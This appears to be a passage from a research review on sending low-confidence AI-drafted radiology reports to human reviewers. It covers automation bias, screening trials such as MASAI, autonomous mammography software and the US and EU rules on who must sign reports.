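Experience protected readers from wrong suggestions completely in one experiment and partly in the other. The brain scan figures are based on 30 ratings per cell. The mammography experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how accurate the readers would have been without a suggestion. Still, a hospital that gives deferred reports to its most junior staff would be choosing the reviewers most likely to accept a wrong draft.

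Training may not be enough to keep reviewers from being misled by a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors who had been trained in how such systems work. Sánchez rates the evidence of harm as suggestive because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

### When AI advice helps

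In one of the stronger trials showing a benefit, described by Sánchez, 685 patients had a colonoscopy with or without software that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. As with mammograms, the software marked something the doctor could check immediately.

How much AI advice helps reviewers depends on its accuracy. Chang Min Park and colleagues in Seoul had readers look for lung cancer on chest X-rays, first alone and then with either an accurate or an inaccurate AI. With the accurate AI, sensitivity rose from 0.53 to 0.63 and specificity from 0.88 to 0.94, while the inaccurate AI brought no improvement (Imaging Technology News, 2023). Park concluded that AI helps only if it is at least as good as the human reader. Selective deferral sends reviewers the drafts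 on which the model is likely to be weakest, so an average gain from AI assistance may not apply to those drafts.

Readers can also be more critical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader made the final decision after seeing a first opinion from either an AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader decided correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised too many false alarms at the chosen threshold.

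Reviewers who distrust the machine too much ignore good advice. In a randomised trial in Sánchez's review, doctors worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A reviewer who distrusts the machine that much might also change a correct draft into a wrong one, and the calculation with 1,000 reports does not include such errors.

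### What should the reviewer see?

A hospital could show reviewers only the image, or also show them the draft, the confidence score or flags on doubtful sentences. No published experiment seems to have compared these options on the same generated reports, so the evidence is indirect.

Showing reviewers only the image removes the draft's influence and adds little time for deferred cases. In the X-ray study, a draft saved 29 seconds per report, so hiding the drafts of 200 deferred X-rays would add about 1.6 hours. For the same number of chest CTs, the pilot study's median times suggest it would add nearly 8 hours.

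But seeing only the image doesn't help if the reviewer finds it as hard as the model did. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam hospital. Only about 37% of the professionals' diagnoses of difficult X-rays were correct, yet their confidence stayed very high. Reviewers like these wouldn't know when to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Hiding the draft could also remove useful information. In the earlier test of optional guidance by Sun and colleagues, results were best when the system decided for each finding whether the radiologist saw the AI's suggestion.

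As a compromise, the reviewer can record an opinion before seeing the draft. The participants in the guided deferral pilot worked this way, and Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses before they consult an AI. The draft can then reveal something the reviewer overlooked without having influenced their first opinion, but this takes longer than editing.

Flags direct attention to particular sentences, which helps reviewers catch invented findings but not missing ones. The software in Acosta and colleagues' pilot highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, right or wrong. If readers search unmarked areas less carefully, as the mammography results suggest, flags could make omissions harder to catch. Flags also take time to review. Chen and colleagues' readers needed a median of 25 seconds for cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

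It isn't known whether a "high confidence" label makes radiologists check a generated report less carefully. Two related results suggest it could. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) quotes Park as saying that people are more susceptible to an AI's suggestions when it performs well. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. If both results carry over to individual scores, a high score would reduce checking and a low one would do little to increase it. This remains a guess, because neither study varied the confidence shown with each output.

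The label would matter least for deferred reports, since reviewers know these were sent to them because of their low scores. It would matter more where radiologists read every report and use the score to decide how closely to look, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues propose for ConRad. It would also matter in a random audit of released reports, which all have high scores. The auditor should therefore read the images before seeing the score or the draft.

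Reviewers' skills may also change as they get used to working with AI. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they started using it. The study only compared two periods, so something else may have caused the drop. But a radiologist who rarely reads an image without an AI-written draft could lose skill in the same way, and a hospital that measured its reviewers only at the start wouldn't notice.

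## Has confidence-based deferral been tested in patient care?

No published prospective study seems to have used a confidence score to decide which AI-written reports, summaries, replies to patients or diagnoses to release and which to send to a clinician, and then measured harm to patients. The closest evidence comes from software that scores images. In the largest randomised trial, with more than 100,000 women, a score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

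### Generated text: simulated patients and old records

Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*, built a system that resembles confidence-based deferral, but they tested it on simulated patients. A chatbot asks about the symptoms, and a model then proposes diagnoses in five separate runs. A program computes the semantic entropy of these diagnoses, scaled from 0 to 1. If it exceeds 0.5, another AI model, not a doctor, reviews the case more closely.

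On 150 cases, the full system found the right diagnosis 49.3% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a version without the safety checks. The full system pooled diagnoses from five runs, while the simpler version had one run. A case counted as right if any of the pooled diagnoses matched the true one, which favoured the full system, so some of the gain may come from having more guesses.

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) tested drug recommendations for epilepsy against the treating doctors' prescriptions. It calls its confidence score retrospective because the researchers chose the thresholds on held-out data to show how accuracy changes with coverage. A clinic would have to fix the threshold beforehand, check it as its patients change, and arrange for someone to review the deferred cases. Matching the doctor's prescription also doesn't prove that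 the drug was the best one, because doctors prescribe partly based on price and availability.

It is also hard to judge whether a deferral is right. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tested models on synthetic cases and let them ask for more information as well as decide or defer. No clinically validated standard exists for whether a case should have gone to a doctor, so the researchers counted each deferral as a missing decision rather than a correct one. A trial with real patients would need such a standard or have to measure the final outcome instead.

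Confidence scores may not be ready for a trial. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), median stated confidence was only a few percentage points lower for unsafe answers than for correct ones in all six conditions tested. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* found that ChatGPT's confidence did not reliably indicate its accuracy in predicting a complication of brain haemorrhage.

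Clinics already use generated advice without confidence scores. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluates a model that gave advice within the electronic records of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. More than half of these recommendations (67) appeared in the clinicians' final notes. However, clinicians fully removed a risk between their first and final notes in 118 cases. The study did not measure what happened to the patients.

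Telling clinicians about a deferral could also do harm. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. If the same happened with reports, a larger share of deferred cases would still be wrong after review.

### One radiologist or two: the MASAI trial

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (double reading). The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could select which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19 of them.

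In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The researchers fixed this cut-off, the top level of the manufacturer's scale, before the trial. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates come from Sánchez's review.

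| Result | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%, which implies that only about 12% of the examinations in the AI group had a second reader.

Interval cancers, which show what screening missed, are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result, either before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. Allowing for chance, the true rate with AI could be from 35% lower to 18% higher than in the other group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening isn't much worse on this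 measure, but not that it is better. None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is the best evidence that a score can direct radiologists' time safely. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so coverage was zero. The AI also helped the radiologists find cancers, and the trial's design doesn't separate that benefit from the effect of the routing. For written reports, the nearest equivalent would be to have one radiologist read every draft and a second check only the doubtful ones.

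### Closing a case without a radiologist

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a CE mark, the approval needed to sell a medical device in the EU, for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. Every examination that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal still goes to at least one radiologist.

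This is selective deferral in the full sense, but there are no results yet from its use on patients. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt it immediately and hopes the certificate will make prospective research easier. The company's best-known study, PRAIM, included more than 460,000 women in Germany between 2021 and 2023 and found more cancers with AI support. According to MedTech Dive, Vara paid for the study, which compared ordinary double reading with AI-supported double reading. It therefore doesn't show how many cancers the software would miss on its own.

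*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. Sending only the high-risk ones to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that is one missed cancer for about every 6,000 women. Compared with double reading, human reading can fall by more than half only if some mammograms have no human reader, so this approach is closer to Vara's mode than to MASAI.

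In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a CE mark for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues tested a commercial tool for this purpose on stored X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. Thoracic radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, and the tool recognised 1,090 of these. It identified 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal.

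The tool had a sensitivity of 99.1%, but 10 of the 130 X-rays it would have released as normal were abnormal. That is a selective risk of 7.7% at a coverage of 8.5%. Only one of the ten had an abnormality that the researchers considered critical, and by the same standard, the hospitals' own radiologists had missed a much larger share of the abnormal X-rays. The tool would have saved little work, because most patients in these hospitals had something abnormal on their X-ray. The researchers identified errors by having experts read the images again, and didn't follow the patients to see whether the missed abnormalities affected their health.

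Sánchez describes a prospective trial of autonomous software that screened 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage, with no specialist checking its answers at the point of care. The software's sensitivity was 87.2%, so it missed about one in eight people with retinal damage, and its specificity was 90.7%. The trial met the targets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had agreed to in advance.

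### Choosing between the AI and the radiologist

The systems so far use the AI's score to decide how much a human should read. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, is a learning-to-defer method, so it also estimates the clinician's reliability. It learns from past cases with an AI score, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed outcome. On stored mammograms from British screening, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, missed cancers at the same rate, and cut clinicians' work by 66%. These figures come from a simulation with recorded opinions, so no radiologist worked with the system and it did not affect any woman's care.

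Learning to defer requires an independent standard, which in breast screening comes from a biopsy or a later mammogram. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out that such methods also fit their score on data similar to the cases they are later used on, so another hospital might need a different deferral rule.

A mammography system shown at the RSNA 2026 radiology conference in Chicago leaves the choice to the radiologist. It sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone in which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. The results below are from Hall (2026), *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct.

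| Reading | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

(The article's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%.) Specificity and overall AUC did not differ significantly between the methods. The low negative predictive value without AI implies that cancers made up a large share of the test cases, probably around half, whereas fewer than 1% of women in ordinary screening have one. Radiologists who expect many cancers may behave differently, and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said larger studies in varied screening populations are needed. Even so, the result is relevant to written reports because it suggests that radiologists can make good use of a warning about when to ignore the AI.

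### Thresholds in new places and after updates

A threshold that worked in one study may not work in another hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The software had higher sensitivity than the first human reader (54.1% vs. 43.7%) and slightly lower specificity (94.3% vs. 95.2%). In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software reduced reading time by 32%.

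The researchers then ran the software on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. These cases differed enough from the retrospective ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. A hospital that had gone straight from the retrospective results to live use would have started with the wrong threshold, even though those results came from a very large sample.

Software updates can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The update improved the score mainly for cancers that radiologists were already finding. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. With either version, more than half of the mammograms followed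 by an interval cancer would therefore have had only one reader under MASAI's rule.

Vara's product includes a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if any of these signals goes outside set limits. Some of the signals come late because a cancer that the software misses may take a year or more to appear.

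### What carries over to written reports

MASAI used a threshold fixed in advance, random assignment and follow-up for later harm in every woman, including those with a normal result. Hospitals could test generated reports in much the same way, with a pilot at each site to set the threshold and an automatic return to full review if errors rise. In *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, Zhang and Fu (2026) propose that evaluations of AI-drafted treatment guidelines count good text withheld as well as bad text released, but they haven't tested this.

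Error rates for cancer screening software don't carry over to chest X-ray reports. The software only checks for signs of cancer, and a missed cancer usually comes to light. A chest X-ray report may make ten claims, and an error in one of them may go unnoticed or unreported. A doctor who examines the patient might notice that the report put an effusion on the wrong side and never tell the radiology department.

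Screening is also much easier to get right than report generation, because few of the women screened have cancer. In MASAI, screening or later diagnosis found cancer in about 8 in 1,000 women in the AI group. A program that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time, so researchers judge these systems by the share of cancers they miss. Generated reports are far from 99% accuracy, and radiologists accepted only 39% of them in Kontogeorgis and colleagues' test.

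The samples also differ in size. The British study had more than 100,000 mammograms with known outcomes, while the calibration sets for generated text in earlier sections had between about 100 and 1,000 cases. Better follow-up of written reports would take a lot of radiologists' time. Suppose 2% of reports contain a serious error under full review, and a hospital group wants to show that the rate under deferral is no higher than 2.4%. If the true rates are equal, a trial would need about 19,000 reports in each group for an 80% chance of showing this. Independent radiologists would have to check all 38,000 against the images, which would take about 1,700 hours at the 160 seconds per X-ray measured in the earlier study of AI drafts.

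### Who has to sign an AI-written report?

US federal rules for hospitals in the Medicare programme (42 CFR 482.26) require the radiologist or other practitioner who interprets an image to sign the report. A radiologist may sign a draft written by AI, but a report on an image that no practitioner has interpreted would not comply. The rules for mammograms are stricter and require every report to name the physician who interpreted the images (21 CFR 900.12), so an American clinic could not use Vara's autonomous mode.

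The FDA decides which uses of a device a company may market, and it doesn't require human review in every case. For example, it authorised the autonomous eye test in 2018. Plans so far for report-writing software keep a radiologist involved. *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a product whose drafts radiologists would check instead of typing a report from scratch. The product has a designation that speeds up FDA review but doesn't permit the company to sell it.

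Since 2025, California has required clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a human. The label is unnecessary if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. Clinics can therefore send some generated clinical text unread if they disclose it, and they could in principle use a confidence score to decide which messages a clinician sees first.

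The European Union has no general rule that a clinician must approve each output of a medical AI system. A device needs a certificate for its intended use, and Vara's certificate covers reporting an image without a radiologist. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them, but it doesn't require a person to check every case. These duties won't apply to medical devices before August 2027, but MedTech Dive reports that Vara already presents its monitoring system as a way to meet them.

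The EU's radiation protection directive (2013/59/Euratom) makes a practitioner clinically responsible for every medical X-ray, which includes evaluating the result. National law and screening guidelines determine whether that practitioner has to look at each image, and Vara acknowledges that some guidelines don't yet permit its autonomous mode. To release generated reports unread, a European hospital would need a device certified for that use and national rules that allow it. Vara's certificate covers only clearly normal screening mammograms, and Oxipit's covers only normal chest X-rays, so neither would allow a hospital to release an unread report that describes a disease.
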